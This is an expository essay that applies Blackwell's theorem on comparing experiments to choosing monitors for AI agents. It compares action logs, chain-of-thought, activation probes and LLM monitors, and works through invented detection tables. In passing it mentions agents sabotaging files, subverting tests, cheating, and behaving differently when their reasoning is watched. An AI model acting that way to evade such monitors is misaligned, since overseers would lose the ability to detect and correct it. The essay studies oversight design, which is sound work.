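# Ranking AI Oversight Signals by Informativeness: Blackwell's Theorem and Its Relaxations

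## Monitoring channels and the overseer's decision

The comparison of experiments is a branch of statistical decision theory that ranks sources of information by how useful they are to somebody who has to act on what they observe. The statistician David Blackwell proved its central theorem in the early 1950s, and economists later used it, for instance in the theory of contracts. An "experiment" here is any source of information, such as a blood test or a smoke alarm, whose result depends, perhaps unreliably, on a fact the observer doesn't know. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) applies the theory to monitoring logs and audits.

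The overseer of an AI system faces the same kind of problem. An AI agent (a language model that works through a task by calling tools, running code or browsing the web) may do what its developers intended, or it may secretly sabotage a file or cheat on a test. The overseer, which can be a person, an institution or another program, usually can't establish directly which of these is happening, so it relies on channels, which are sources of observations that depend on what the agent is doing. Every channel takes computing, engineering or staff time, so an overseer with limited resources would like to know which one is best, but "best" is harder to define than it seems.

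### What an overseer can observe

According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, a misbehavior classifier can use the agent's prompt, actions, final output and internal activations. If the agent's model reasons in words before acting, the classifier can also use its chain-of-thought.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including the plans the agent considered and rejected. A plain action log holds only the commands and their results, without the reasoning. The final output contains even less, only the answer or the finished code.

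Chain-of-thought is the text that a model writes while working toward an answer or an action. It appeals to overseers because it can reveal an intention to misbehave in plain language. However, Saxe, Shlegeris and colleagues (2025) stress in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring it, like every other known oversight method, misses some misbehavior.

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it runs. People cannot read them like a log, so developers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built systems in which a probe that needs little compute runs first and a language model examines whatever the probe flags. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's probes cover all layers of the network,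 while Google DeepMind's cover a single middle layer. Both systems look for misuse by customers rather than misbehavior by the model itself. To detect misbehavior by the model, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a stack that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders.

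Another model often sits between the raw record and the overseer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that developers now commonly have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain-of-thought, or both. Guan and colleagues tested three such monitors. One received only the chain-of-thought, another received only tool calls, tool responses and the final answer, and a third received everything.

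### What an overseer decides

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention, and treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Intervention can take several forms. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), a detection triggers automated safeguards or a human review. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* mentions the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model.

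For most purposes, the overseer's options can be limited to allowing the run, sending it to a reviewer, stopping it, or retraining the model. Which of these are available depends on when the oversight takes place. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes audits before deployment, monitoring during operation, and investigation of incidents. An investigator, for example, can no longer stop the run that caused the incident.

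The mistakes also differ in severity. Stopping a harmless run loses some work, but allowing a harmful one may lose much more, depending on what the agent has access to. A review takes about the same effort whether or not there was anything to find.

### States, channels and two invented monitors

The theory starts from a list of states, which are the possible answers to what the overseer wants to know about the AI system. The list depends on the decision the overseer faces. The simplest list has two states, *benign* and *misbehaving*, and it suits an overseer deciding whether to stop or allow a run. Deciding whether to retrain the model calls for a different list, because the overseer would then rather know whether the model has a standing tendency to misbehave.

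A channel is a table of probabilities. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) give the table one row for each state and one column for each possible observation, so every row adds up to 1. Suppose an overseer can choose between two monitors. Monitor A reads the action log, monitor C reads the chain-of-thought, and each either flags a run or does not. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

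| State | A flags | A is silent | C flags | C is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Benign | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A monitor's detection rate is the probability that it flags the agent when the agent is misbehaving, which is 50% for A and 90% for C. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags the agent when the agent is benign, which is 1% for A and 20% for C. With two states and a yes-or-no flag, these two rates determine the whole table.

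The table describes only the flags, not the material they are based on. The full action log is also a channel, but nobody could write out its table, which would need a column for every log an agent could produce. Even for a flag, filling in the numbers requires runs whose true state the tester knows independently. Guan and colleagues got some of these runs by giving agents a coding task that has no honest solution, so if the tests pass, the agent must have subverted them.

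A flag on its own doesn't give the overseer the probability that a run is misbehaving. For that it also needs a prior, the probability of each state before anybody observes anything. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of a state given the observation:

$$P(\text{misbehaving} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{P(\text{misbehaving}) \times P(\text{flag} \mid \text{misbehaving})}{P(\text{flag})}$$

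With a prior of 1%, 10,000 runs would include, on average, 100 misbehaving runs and 9,900 benign ones. Suppose Monitor A flags 50 of the misbehaving runs and 99 of the benign ones. Then 50 of its 149 flags are correct, and the posterior probability of misbehavior after a flag is about 34%. If Monitor C flags 90 misbehaving runs and 1,980 benign ones, 90 of its 2,070 flags are correct, and the posterior is about 4.3%.

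The gap comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is in one state than in the other. A flag from A is 50 times more probable if the run is misbehaving, while a flag from C is only 4.5 times more probable, so A looks like a much better monitor judged by its flags. But a run that C leaves unflagged is less likely to be misbehaving (about 1 in 793) than one that A leaves unflagged (about 1 in 197). An overseer that wants grounds for stopping a run therefore has reason to look at a different column of the table than one that wants grounds for leaving it alone.

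### The value of a channel

To go further, the overseer has to put its aims into numbers. A decision problem consists of a set of possible actions, a payoff for each action in each state, and a prior. The overseer chooses a rule, which assigns an action to every observation it might get. Each rule has an expected payoff, and the value of a channel is the expected payoff of the best rule that uses it:

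$$V = \sum_{s} \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, P(s \mid \theta)\, u(a, \theta)$$

Here θ is the state, *s* the observation, *a* the action, *p* the prior, *P* the channel's table and *u* the payoff. For each observation, the overseer picks the action with the highest average payoff given that observation, and the formula adds up the results. Liang subtracts the best payoff available without a channel to get the channel's gain. This payoff is the same for every channel, so subtracting it can't affect a ranking.

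Suppose an overseer with monitor A can only stop or allow each run. Stopping a benign run incurs a loss of 1, allowing a misbehaving run incurs a loss of 50, and correct decisions incur no loss. (Older statistical work uses losses where economists use payoffs, and *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* remarks that the two descriptions are equivalent.) At a 1% prior probability of misbehavior, an overseer without a monitor does best to allow everything, since the expected loss per run is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, compared with 0.99 for stopping everything. With monitor A, the overseer does best to stop the flagged runs and allow the others. Misses then add 0.01 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.25 to the expected loss and false alarms add 0.99 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01, for a total of about 0.26. Monitor A therefore has a value of −0.26 and a gain of 0.24.

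That gain depends on both the monitor and the decision problem. If a miss were only as bad as a false alarm, A would not help the overseer, because a flagged run is still benign about two times in three, so the best rule would be to allow every run.

The value of a channel depends on the available actions as well as the costs. In one of Liang's exercises, two states are equally probable and a channel points to the true one with probability 3/4. The decision maker has to name the state, for a payoff of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With one reading of the channel, the expected payoff is 3/4. Two independent readings are both right with probability 9/16 and disagree with probability 6/16, in which case the decision maker has even odds of guessing correctly. The expected payoff is therefore 9/16 + 3/16, which is still 3/4. The second reading adds information about the state but doesn't raise the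 expected payoff when the only available actions are naming one state or the other.

Suppose the channel stays the same, but the decision maker gains a third action, referral to a human reviewer, with a payoff of 0.8 in either state. A single reading is now useless, because acting on it yields 0.75 and referring every case yields 0.8. Two readings are still useful. They agree 10 times out of 16, and when they agree they are right 9 times in 10. The decision maker can act on those cases and refer the rest, for an expected payoff of about 0.86.

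### Ranking channels without a prior or costs

Each of these calculations needed a prior and a set of payoffs, but an overseer of AI agents often has no firm figures for either. Monitoring is partly meant to find out how often a new model misbehaves. The harm from missed misbehavior depends on where the agent works, and a developer may build one monitor for many customers whose payoffs it will never learn. Can we call one channel better than another without knowing the overseer's prior and payoffs?

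When each monitor is reduced to a single score, the ranking can depend on which score is used. At a prior of 1%, accuracy, the share of runs that a monitor classifies correctly, is 98.5% for A and 80.1% for C. But a monitor that never flagged anything would reach 99%. Guan and colleagues reject accuracy for comparisons between models because it changes with the frequency of the behavior, even when the monitor's error rates stay fixed. They instead multiply the detection rate by the share of benign runs that the monitor does not flag, which puts C ahead of A, at 0.72 to 0.495.

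The score removes the dependence on the prior, as intended, but it can't remove the dependence on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Any single score trades one against the other at some rate, and a particular overseer need not accept that rate. So far, nothing settles whether A or C is the better monitor.

Blackwell's approach, which uses no scores, counts one channel as better than another only if it is worth at least as much in every decision problem, whatever the prior and the payoffs. Liang calls this a strong condition and warns that it will leave most pairs of channels unranked. Blackwell's theorem shows that the condition ranks a pair exactly when the weaker channel is a garbling of the stronger, meaning that somebody could produce the weaker channel by processing the stronger one's output or adding noise to it.

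Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman introduced this requirement in 1949, before the theorem, and Blackwell (1951) adopted it in *Comparison of Experiments*. Their definition avoids the need for a prior by listing the expected loss in each state separately. With the losses used above, the rule "stop whenever A flags" has an expected loss of 25 if the run is misbehaving and 0.01 if it is benign, whatever the prior. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every set of actions, every such list of losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first.

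Blackwell also considered a second comparison, based on whether randomization can turn the outcome of one experiment into a substitute for the outcome of the other. He proved that an experiment that passes this second test is also more informative in the first sense. He could prove the converse only for two states, and he reported the general case as open. Sherman and Charles Stein soon proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction with a new proof. The same paper shows that with only two states, the comparison depends only on errors of the first and second kind, which for a monitor are false alarms and misses.

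## Blackwell's theorem: when one channel is better for every decision

There are infinitely many decision problems, so nobody can compare two channels on each one. Blackwell's theorem reduces the comparison to a condition on the two channels' tables, which a computer can check.

Take two channels with finitely many possible observations and write their tables as *P* and *Q*, with the same states as rows. The theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent, so either all of them hold or none does:

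1. *P* is worth at least as much as *Q* in every decision problem.
2. *Q* is a garbling of *P*, meaning that *Q* = *PK* for some table *K* whose entries are probabilities and whose rows each add up to 1.
3. At every prior, the posteriors that *P* produces are more spread out than those that *Q* produces, around the same mean.

If they hold, *P* dominates *Q*. The table *K* has one row for each observation of *P* and one column for each observation of *Q*. Its entry *K*(*s*, *t*) is the probability of reporting *t* after seeing *s*, so the equation *Q* = *PK* means that

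$$Q(t \mid \theta) = \sum_s P(s \mid \theta)\, K(s, t)$$

for every state θ and every observation *t*. The state does not appear in *K*, because whoever does the garbling has only *s* to work from, and perhaps a random number generator.

Suppose monitor A's flags reach the overseer through an alert system that loses one flag in five at random. The overseer then has a different channel, monitor B, with a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. With *misbehaving* as the first row and *flag* as the first column, the garbling is

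$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.50 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 & 0.60 \\ 0.008 & 0.992 \end{pmatrix}$$

The middle table is *K*. A flag survives with probability 0.8, and silence always stays silence.

The condition on posteriors is easiest to see by counting runs. At a prior of 1%, A flags 149 of 10,000 runs, and about 34% of those are misbehaving. Among the 9,851 runs it doesn't flag, the share is about 0.51%. B loses about 30 of A's 149 flags. About 34% of the runs B still flags are misbehaving, but the 30 or so runs whose flags were lost join its unflagged group and raise the share there to 0.61%. Splitting that group into a large one at 0.51% and a small one at 34% turns B's posteriors into A's. The split doesn't change the average, so statisticians call A's posteriors a mean-preserving spread of B's.

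"More spread out" has to mean split in this way, because a higher variance is not enough. Liang points out that variance ranks every pair of channels, while the theorem's conditions leave some pairs unranked. The ranking by variance can also change with the prior. At a prior of 1%, A's posteriors have a higher variance than C's (0.0016 to 0.0003), but at 50% the order is reversed (0.079 to 0.124). Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, is not enough either. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with code, gives a version of the posterior condition, going back to the statistician DeGroot, in which the better channel must reduce expected uncertainty at least as much by every concave measure. Entropy is only one of these measures, so a channel can reduce entropy more than another without dominating it.

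### Why a garbling is never worth more

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose *Q* = *PK*, and an overseer has a rule for acting on *Q*. If it gets *P* instead, it can observe *s*, draw a made-up observation *t* with the probabilities in row *s* of *K*, and follow its rule for *t*. In every state, the made-up observation has the same distribution as a real one from *Q*. The overseer therefore gets the same expected payoff in every state as it would with *Q*, whatever its prior, and the best rule for *P* does at least as well.

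For instance, an overseer with monitor A could discard a random fifth of its flags and do exactly as well as with B, so A can't be worth less than B. With the losses and prior used earlier (1 for stopping a benign run, 50 for allowing a misbehaving one, and a 1% prior), A has a value of −0.26 and B of −0.31.

The posteriors lead to the same conclusion. With B, the overseer has to treat all 9,881 silent runs alike, and it does best to allow them. With A, it can allow 9,851 of them and stop the other 30. It could still allow all of them, so splitting a group can't lower its best expected payoff. The best available payoff is a convex function of the posterior because it is the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. Spreading out the input of a convex function without changing its mean can't lower the average output.

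### Testing monitors A and C

Does C dominate A? If so, an overseer who sees only C's output can imitate A by flagging a run with some probability *x* when C flags it and some probability *y* when C is silent. These probabilities have to reproduce both of A's rates:

$$\begin{aligned} 0.90x + 0.10y &= 0.50 \\ 0.20x + 0.80y &= 0.01 \end{aligned}$$

The only solution is *x* = 0.57 and *y* = −0.13, but a probability can't be negative. If the overseer passes on just enough of C's flags to detect half of the misbehaving runs, it also flags about 11% of the benign runs, while A flags only 1% of them. Removing the extra false alarms would require a negative *y*.

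For the other direction, the equations are 0.50*x* + 0.50*y* = 0.90 and 0.01*x* + 0.99*y* = 0.20. Their solution is *x* = 1.61 and *y* = 0.19, which is impossible because *x* is a probability and can't exceed 1. Even if the overseer repeats every flag from A, it detects only half of the misbehaving runs. To reach C's 90%, it would also have to flag 80% of the runs A doesn't flag, which would mean flagging about 80% of all benign runs, compared with C's 20%. The overseer can't reproduce either monitor's rates from the other's flags, so the two monitors are incomparable.

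Likelihood ratios give the same answer more quickly. Processing a channel's output can only average the likelihood ratios of its observations. C's ratios are 4.5 for a flag and 0.125 for silence, and A's are 50 and about 0.51. No average of C's ratios reaches 50, and no average of A's falls to 0.125, so neither channel dominates the other. B's ratios of 50 and about 0.60 both lie within A's range, so A dominates B. Liu proves a general version of this test for channels with as many possible observations as there are states. Apart from degenerate cases, each observation of *Q* can then be written in only one way as a weighted combination of *P*'s observations, and *P* dominates *Q* exactly when none of the weights is negative.

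With more observations than states, the equations usually have many solutions, and at least one must consist of probabilities for the imitation to work. In an example from QuantEcon, a channel has three observations, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. The channel to imitate has two observations, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 in one state and the reverse in the other. One solution would report the first of these two observations with probabilities 1.03, 0.43 and 0.03 after the three original observations, which is impossible because 1.03 is greater than 1. The only valid solution uses 1, 0.5 and 0, so it always reports the first observation after the first original one, always reports the second after the third, and tosses a fair coin after the middle one.

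Finding such a solution is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves routinely:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{find } & K(s,t) \ge 0 \\ \text{with } & \sum_t K(s,t) = 1 \ \text{ for every } s \\ \text{and } & \sum_s P(s \mid \theta)\,K(s,t) = Q(t \mid \theta) \ \text{ for every } \theta \text{ and } t \end{aligned}$$

The software either returns a garbling or shows that none exists. QuantEcon's code instead searches for the *K* that brings *PK* as close to *Q* as possible. In the example, the remaining distance is about 0.000000005, which is rounding error. With *P* and *Q* swapped, the search gets no closer than 0.14.

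The test requires exact equality, which makes it fragile. If B's false-alarm rate were 0.79% instead of 0.80%, a difference of one false alarm in 10,000 benign runs, a flag from B would have a likelihood ratio of 50.6. That is just outside A's range, so A would no longer dominate B.

### The decision problem behind a failed test

The harder half of the theorem is that if *P* is worth at least as much as *Q* in every decision problem, then *Q* is a garbling of *P*. The usual proof shows the contrapositive by assuming that *Q* is not a garbling of *P* and constructing a decision problem in which *Q* is worth more.

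Liang starts from the set of all tables that an overseer could produce by processing *P*'s output. The set is convex, because tossing a coin to choose between two ways of processing is itself a way of processing. If *Q* is not in the set, the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that a flat surface can be drawn with *Q* on one side and the whole set on the other. Such a surface amounts to a list of numbers *v*(*t*, θ), one for each cell of the table, with

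$$\sum_{t,\theta} v(t,\theta)\, Q(t \mid \theta) \;>\; \sum_{t,\theta} v(t,\theta)\, (PK)(t \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } K$$

To complete the proof, we read *v* as a table of payoffs. Each observation *t* of *Q* names an action, and *v*(*t*, θ) is the payoff of that action in state θ. If all states are equally probable, the left side is proportional to the expected payoff of an overseer who sees *Q* and takes the action named by the observation. The right side covers every rule that an overseer who sees *P* could follow, so *Q* is worth more than *P* in this decision problem.

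For monitors A and C, these payoffs are easy to find. Suppose that half of all runs are misbehaving and that the overseer's payoff is 1 for stopping a misbehaving run, −10 for stopping a benign run, and 0 for allowing a run. An overseer with A stops the flagged runs and expects 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.20 per run. An overseer with C would lose 0.55 per run by stopping the flagged ones, so it allows everything and gets 0. If the payoff for stopping a benign run is −1 instead, stopping the flagged runs yields 0.35 with C and 0.245 with A. Neither monitor can imitate the other, so which one an overseer should prefer depends on how it weighs false alarms against detections.

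The assumption that half of all runs misbehave is unrealistic but harmless, because the prior and the payoffs appear only as a product in the formula for a channel's value. A change in one can therefore offset a change in the other. At a prior of 1%, the two overseers' preferences stay the same if a miss is 9.9 times as bad as a false alarm for the one who prefers A, and 99 times as bad for the one who prefers C. For the same reason, a channel that is at least as good for all payoffs at one prior is at least as good for all payoffs at every prior, provided that the first prior gives every state a nonzero probability.

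*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* proves the hard half with a game instead. If *P* is at least as good as *Q* in every decision problem, then for each problem some way of processing *P* does as well as *Q*, but it could differ from problem to problem. The theorem says that a single *K* works for all of them. In the game, one player chooses a decision rule for *Q* along with its losses, and tries to make the garbled *P* do worse than *Q*. The opponent chooses the garbling and tries to prevent this. The game has an equilibrium, so the opponent has one garbling of *P* that does no worse than *Q* for any choice of losses. This garbling must reproduce *Q* exactly, because otherwise some cell of the garbled table would have a higher probability than in *Q*, and the first player could win by attaching a loss to that cell alone.

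### Why many pairs stay unranked

Dominance is only a partial order. Two channels are unranked if each is better than the other for at least one decision problem, as with A and C. Dominance is also transitive. If A dominates B and B dominates a fourth monitor, then A dominates the fourth monitor, because two garblings in a row are also a garbling.

A channel that reveals the state with certainty is at the top of the order, and one whose output has the same probabilities in every state is at the bottom. Some families of channels between them can be fully ranked. One of Liang's exercises concerns two-state channels that point to the true state with the same probability *q* in both states. As long as *q* is at least one half, a channel with a higher *q* dominates one with a lower *q*. A and C do not belong to such a family, because A makes most of its errors on misbehaving runs and C makes more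 of its errors on benign ones.

Two channels can be incomparable even when neither is noisy. A noiseless channel sorts the states into groups and reports which group the true state is in. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI evaluation, ranks observers by what they can tell apart. It cites Blackwell's order as a precedent, in which the finer structure can reproduce the coarser one but not the reverse. If neither grouping is finer than the other, neither channel can reproduce the other. For example, a perfect detector of sabotage and a perfect detector of cheating on tests are incomparable.

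Two different channels can also dominate each other, because dominance does not depend on how observations are labeled. For example, a monitor that flags exactly the runs that A does not flag is just as useful as A to an overseer who knows this.

### Is "every decision problem" too much to ask?

A natural objection is that the class of all decision problems is too wide to single out useful information. One can invent a payoff that makes almost any piece of information valuable, so if every payoff counts, every difference between two channels counts too, including differences that no real overseer would care about. On this view, capturing what people normally mean by useful information requires narrowing the set of goals or limiting the decision maker's computation.

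The analyst decides what is worth knowing when choosing the list of states; Blackwell's theorem doesn't determine this. Payoffs in a decision problem can depend only on the state and the action. If the only states are *benign* and *misbehaving*, a channel that reports the agent's programming style has no value in any decision problem unless style is related to misbehavior. The theorem's "every decision problem" therefore covers only decisions about the listed states.

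When one channel dominates another, it is at least as good for every aim in the class, so an overseer with ordinary aims can rely on the ranking even if the class also includes absurd ones.

The objection has more force when the theorem finds no dominance. Torgersen, in *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection*, follows Erich Lehmann in warning that decision problems irrelevant to a given situation can spoil the overall comparison. The version of B with a false-alarm rate of 0.79% is an example. With equally probable states and a choice between stopping and allowing, it beats A only for overseers who consider stopping a benign run about 48 to 51 times as bad as stopping a misbehaving run is good. Even they gain almost nothing from using B instead of A. All other overseers choosing between these two actions would either prefer A or not care, yet the two monitors are incomparable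 under the theorem. Torgersen adds that criteria developed by Lucien Le Cam can help identify which decision problems are responsible.

If we leave out the uninteresting problems, the garbling test no longer matches the ranking. Yang and Yang (2026) show in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* that, for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, no ranking weaker than Blackwell's can be described both by the value of channels and by the information they add, as Blackwell's can. The class of problems has to include those with a single action, where no channel makes a difference. For the two descriptions to match, whenever the class includes two problems, it must also include the problem that offers the actions of both. Merging single-action problems in this way produces every decision problem with finitely many actions, so the class is as wide as before.

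Rankings over narrower sets of decisions can still be useful, and Lehmann proposed one in 1988. But the overseer then has to defend its choice of decisions, and it can no longer rank two channels just by checking whether one can be made from the other. I don't think the wider class is a mistake, because a test that needs no information about the overseer has to cover all of those decisions.

### From dominance to a choice of monitor

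The practical argument is short: A dominates B, so prefer A. It relies on five premises, which the theorem takes for granted.

1. The list of states is complete, in that it includes every distinction that matters to the overseer. Suppose misbehavior is half sabotage and half cheating on tests. A could reach its 50% detection rate by catching 90% of the sabotage and 10% of the cheating, while a monitor with B's rates catches none of the sabotage and 80% of the cheating. On the two-state table A dominates, but an overseer worried about cheating should choose the other monitor.
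2. The overseer makes the best use of what it observes. An overseer that is too busy to read A's reports, or that misjudges what they imply, may do better with something simpler.
3. The tables are known. The overseer needs them to establish the ranking, and it needs them again to work out when a flag justifies stopping a run.
4. The AI system's behavior doesn't depend on the channel. If an agent acts differently when it knows that someone is reading its chain-of-thought, then switching monitors changes the prior, the table or both, and the calculation compares channels in a situation that no longer exists.
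5. Observation is free. The value formula has no term for the cost of running a monitor.

An overseer can be consistent and still violate the second premise. Yang and Yang consider people who systematically distort their posteriors, for example by always overreacting to evidence. They find that the two descriptions of the ranking still match only if the distorted rule is equivalent to Bayes' rule applied to relabeled beliefs. Under other distortions, more information in Blackwell's sense may not lead to better decisions.

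A small difference in cost can reverse a ranking. At the losses used above, A reduces the overseer's loss by about 0.048 per run compared with B, which is about a twentieth of the loss from stopping one benign run. If A costs over 0.048 more per run than B, B is the better choice. Liang subtracts each channel's cost from its value, so dominance alone no longer determines which channel to choose.

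Examining runs also takes effort, so an overseer with a decent automated report might examine fewer itself and make worse decisions as a result. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a similar situation, in which a person receives a signal from an AI system and can also gather information independently. Some signals make the person's decisions worse on average than no signal would, and sending such a signal more often makes them worse still. Yet each increase in frequency is an improvement in Blackwell's sense, since the person could undo it by ignoring some of the messages. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which compares channels on the assumption that everything else the overseer knows stays the same.

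Even if all five premises hold, the argument only supports choosing A instead of B. B may still help an overseer who already has A, because dominance depends only on each channel's own table, not on how the two channels' errors are related. If B is A with some flags lost, adding B to A achieves nothing. But suppose B is a separate monitor with those same rates, and its errors are independent of A's in each state. An overseer who stops every run that either monitor flags then detects 70% of the misbehaving runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 1.8%. At the losses used above, the overseer's expected loss falls from 0.26 to 0.17.

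Blackwell proved in 1951 that if A dominates B, then A together with a third channel dominates B together with the same channel, provided the third is independent of both. Without independence, adding the third channel can overturn the ranking. For example, a securely encrypted log is useless by itself, so any monitor dominates it, but an overseer who also holds the key would usually prefer the log.

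## Logs, chain-of-thought and activations: which rankings hold by construction

The garbling test needs both channels' tables, and nobody can write out the table of a full action log. The overseer can do without the tables if a program produces channel B from channel A's output and uses nothing else that depends on the state. The program is then the garbling *K*, so A dominates B whatever the tables contain.

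### Pairs, extracts and summaries

An overseer who receives both an action log and a chain-of-thought can always ignore the chain-of-thought, so the pair dominates the log. The garbling turns each pair of observations (*s*, *t*) into *s*:

$$K\big((s,t),\,s'\big) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Liang describes the same step, going from two readings of a channel to one, as forgetting the second reading. This step works no matter how the two channels are related, because it ignores *t*. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, the monitor that received everything therefore had a channel at least as good as either of the other two monitors' channels.

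A log cut to its last hundred lines is a garbling of the full log. Liu notes that a developer can deliberately degrade a rich log, but a poor log may not support every policy that the rich one does. *What Lies Beyond Perception* proves a related result for noiseless observers. If two situations look the same to an observer, anything it computes from what it sees, such as a verdict or a flag, is also the same for both. Analyzing the last hundred lines therefore cannot distinguish two runs that differ only in earlier lines.

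A summary of the chain-of-thought is also a garbling, even if a knowledgeable language model writes it. *K* can include the model's general knowledge of programming or of how agents usually cheat, because that knowledge is the same whether this run is benign or misbehaving. *K* cannot include further information about this run, so if the model also reads the action log, its summary is a garbling of the two texts together, but perhaps not of the chain-of-thought alone.

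The argument can also fail if the agent summarizes its own reasoning. Suppose the state is whether the agent has a standing tendency to cheat. An agent with that tendency may summarize the same text differently from one without it, so *K* would depend on the state. The argument can fail in the same way if the agent answers follow-up questions. Guan and colleagues asked agents such questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the replies, which made misbehavior and other properties easier to detect in many of their environments.

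Every monitor's flag is a garbling of what the monitor read. But a ranking of two records does not carry over to flags made from them. Even if the full action log dominated the full chain-of-thought, the flags of monitors A and C would still be incomparable, because A discards much of what the log contains.

A channel made by processing another also adds no information for someone who already has the original. Comparing the two channels' tables alone can't establish this. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) show in *Comparisons of Signals* that one channel is at least as valuable as another, whatever other channels the decision maker has, exactly when each of its observations either reveals the state or determines what the other channel would have shown. A full log determines its own last hundred lines, so no third channel can make those lines more valuable than the full log. The condition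 fails for A and the alert system that randomly loses a fifth of A's flags, because a flag from A doesn't determine whether the alert arrives.

### Output and reasoning

Nobody produces an agent's output by summarizing its reasoning, or the reverse, so the argument about processing doesn't settle which of the two is better. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare them with a diagram of what influences what:

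$$X \to Z, \qquad (X, Z) \to O, \qquad (X, O) \to Y$$

*X* is the prompt, *Z* the chain-of-thought, *O* the output (the final action or answer), and *Y* the attribute that the overseer wants to detect, such as whether a piece of code bypasses its tests. The key assumption is that the prompt and the output determine *Y*, possibly with some randomness, and that the chain-of-thought affects *Y* only through the output. An overseer who already knows the prompt and the output therefore learns nothing more about *Y* from the chain-of-thought.

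It follows that, once the overseer knows the prompt, the reasoning is a garbling of the output with respect to *Y*. For a given prompt *x*,

$$P(z \mid y, x) = \sum_o P(o \mid y, x)\, P(z \mid o, x)$$

This is the garbling equation with *Y* as the state and *K*(*o*, *z*) = *P*(*z* | *o*, *x*). A garbling only has to reproduce the right probabilities, so it can go from output to reasoning even though the agent writes its reasoning first and the output depends on it.

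Suppose an agent performs the same clean-up task 1,000 times. Its reasoning mentions disk space in 200 runs, and in 160 of those it deletes an old folder. In the other 800 runs, it deletes the folder 40 times. Half of all deletions, at random, destroy something the customer needed, and the overseer wants to detect these losses.

An overseer who sees only the output can invent a report about the reasoning. The overseer reports "mentions disk space" with probability 160/200 = 0.8 after a deletion and 40/800 = 0.05 otherwise. The real reasoning mentions disk space in 80 of the 100 harmful runs and 120 of the 900 harmless ones. The invented reports match these counts on average, so they are as useful as real reports for any decision that depends only on whether there was harm.

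The result is almost trivial if the prompt and output together reveal the state *Y* with certainty. The dominance comes from choosing a state that is a property of the output.

### How large the gap can be

Anwar and colleagues also limit how much accuracy an overseer can lose by reading the reasoning instead of the output. Accuracy here is the probability that an ideal overseer, who knows all the relevant probabilities, guesses *Y* correctly. Their bound is

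$$0 \le \text{Acc}_{\text{output}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{reasoning}} \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; O \mid X, Z)}$$

The conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *O* | *X*, *Z*) is the average reduction in uncertainty about *Y* (measured as entropy) from learning *O* when *X* and *Z* are known. The lower limit of zero follows from dominance, applied to the decision problem of guessing *Y*. The upper limit comes from comparing the overseer's posteriors before and after it sees the output. The probability of the best guess can't rise by more than the total difference between the two posteriors, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that difference in terms of the mutual information.

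In the clean-up example, the mutual information is about 0.09 with natural logarithms, so the bound allows a gap of 42 percentage points. The actual gap is zero, because harm is so rare that an overseer with either channel can do no better than guess "harmless" every time, which is right in 90% of runs. The bound could be tightened to 21 points, because the best guess can gain at most half of the total difference between the posteriors.

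The accuracy gap can also be zero when one channel is worth more than the other. The output and the reasoning have the same accuracy, but suppose the overseer can restore the folder from a backup. It loses 1 if it restores the folder unnecessarily and 5 if it fails to restore something the customer needed. With the output, it restores after every deletion and has an expected loss of 0.10 per run. With the reasoning, it does best to restore whenever the agent mentioned disk space, and its expected loss is 0.22, so the output is worth more.

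The mutual information is large only if the reasoning leaves open which output will follow and *Y* differs between the outputs that remain possible. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, the chain-of-thought correctly describes a recursive algorithm, but the finished code crashes because the agent later chose to pass a large matrix by value. If the question is only whether the output will contain any code, the same reasoning is nearly as informative as the output.

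Even with harm in the output as the state, the ranking has conditions:

- The overseer must know the prompt. If the output deletes some log files, whether that counts as misbehavior may depend on whether the user asked to keep them. An overseer without the prompt could learn this from reasoning that repeats the instruction.
- It must have the whole output. A log that omits commands run by a background process is a garbling of the output, and nothing guarantees that it dominates the reasoning.
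- The output must arrive before the decision. If the overseer has to step in before the agent acts, an action log that it receives afterwards is of no use.

The ranking also assumes an ideal overseer, so it is compatible with Guan and colleagues' finding that real monitors did better when they saw only the reasoning than when they saw only the actions.

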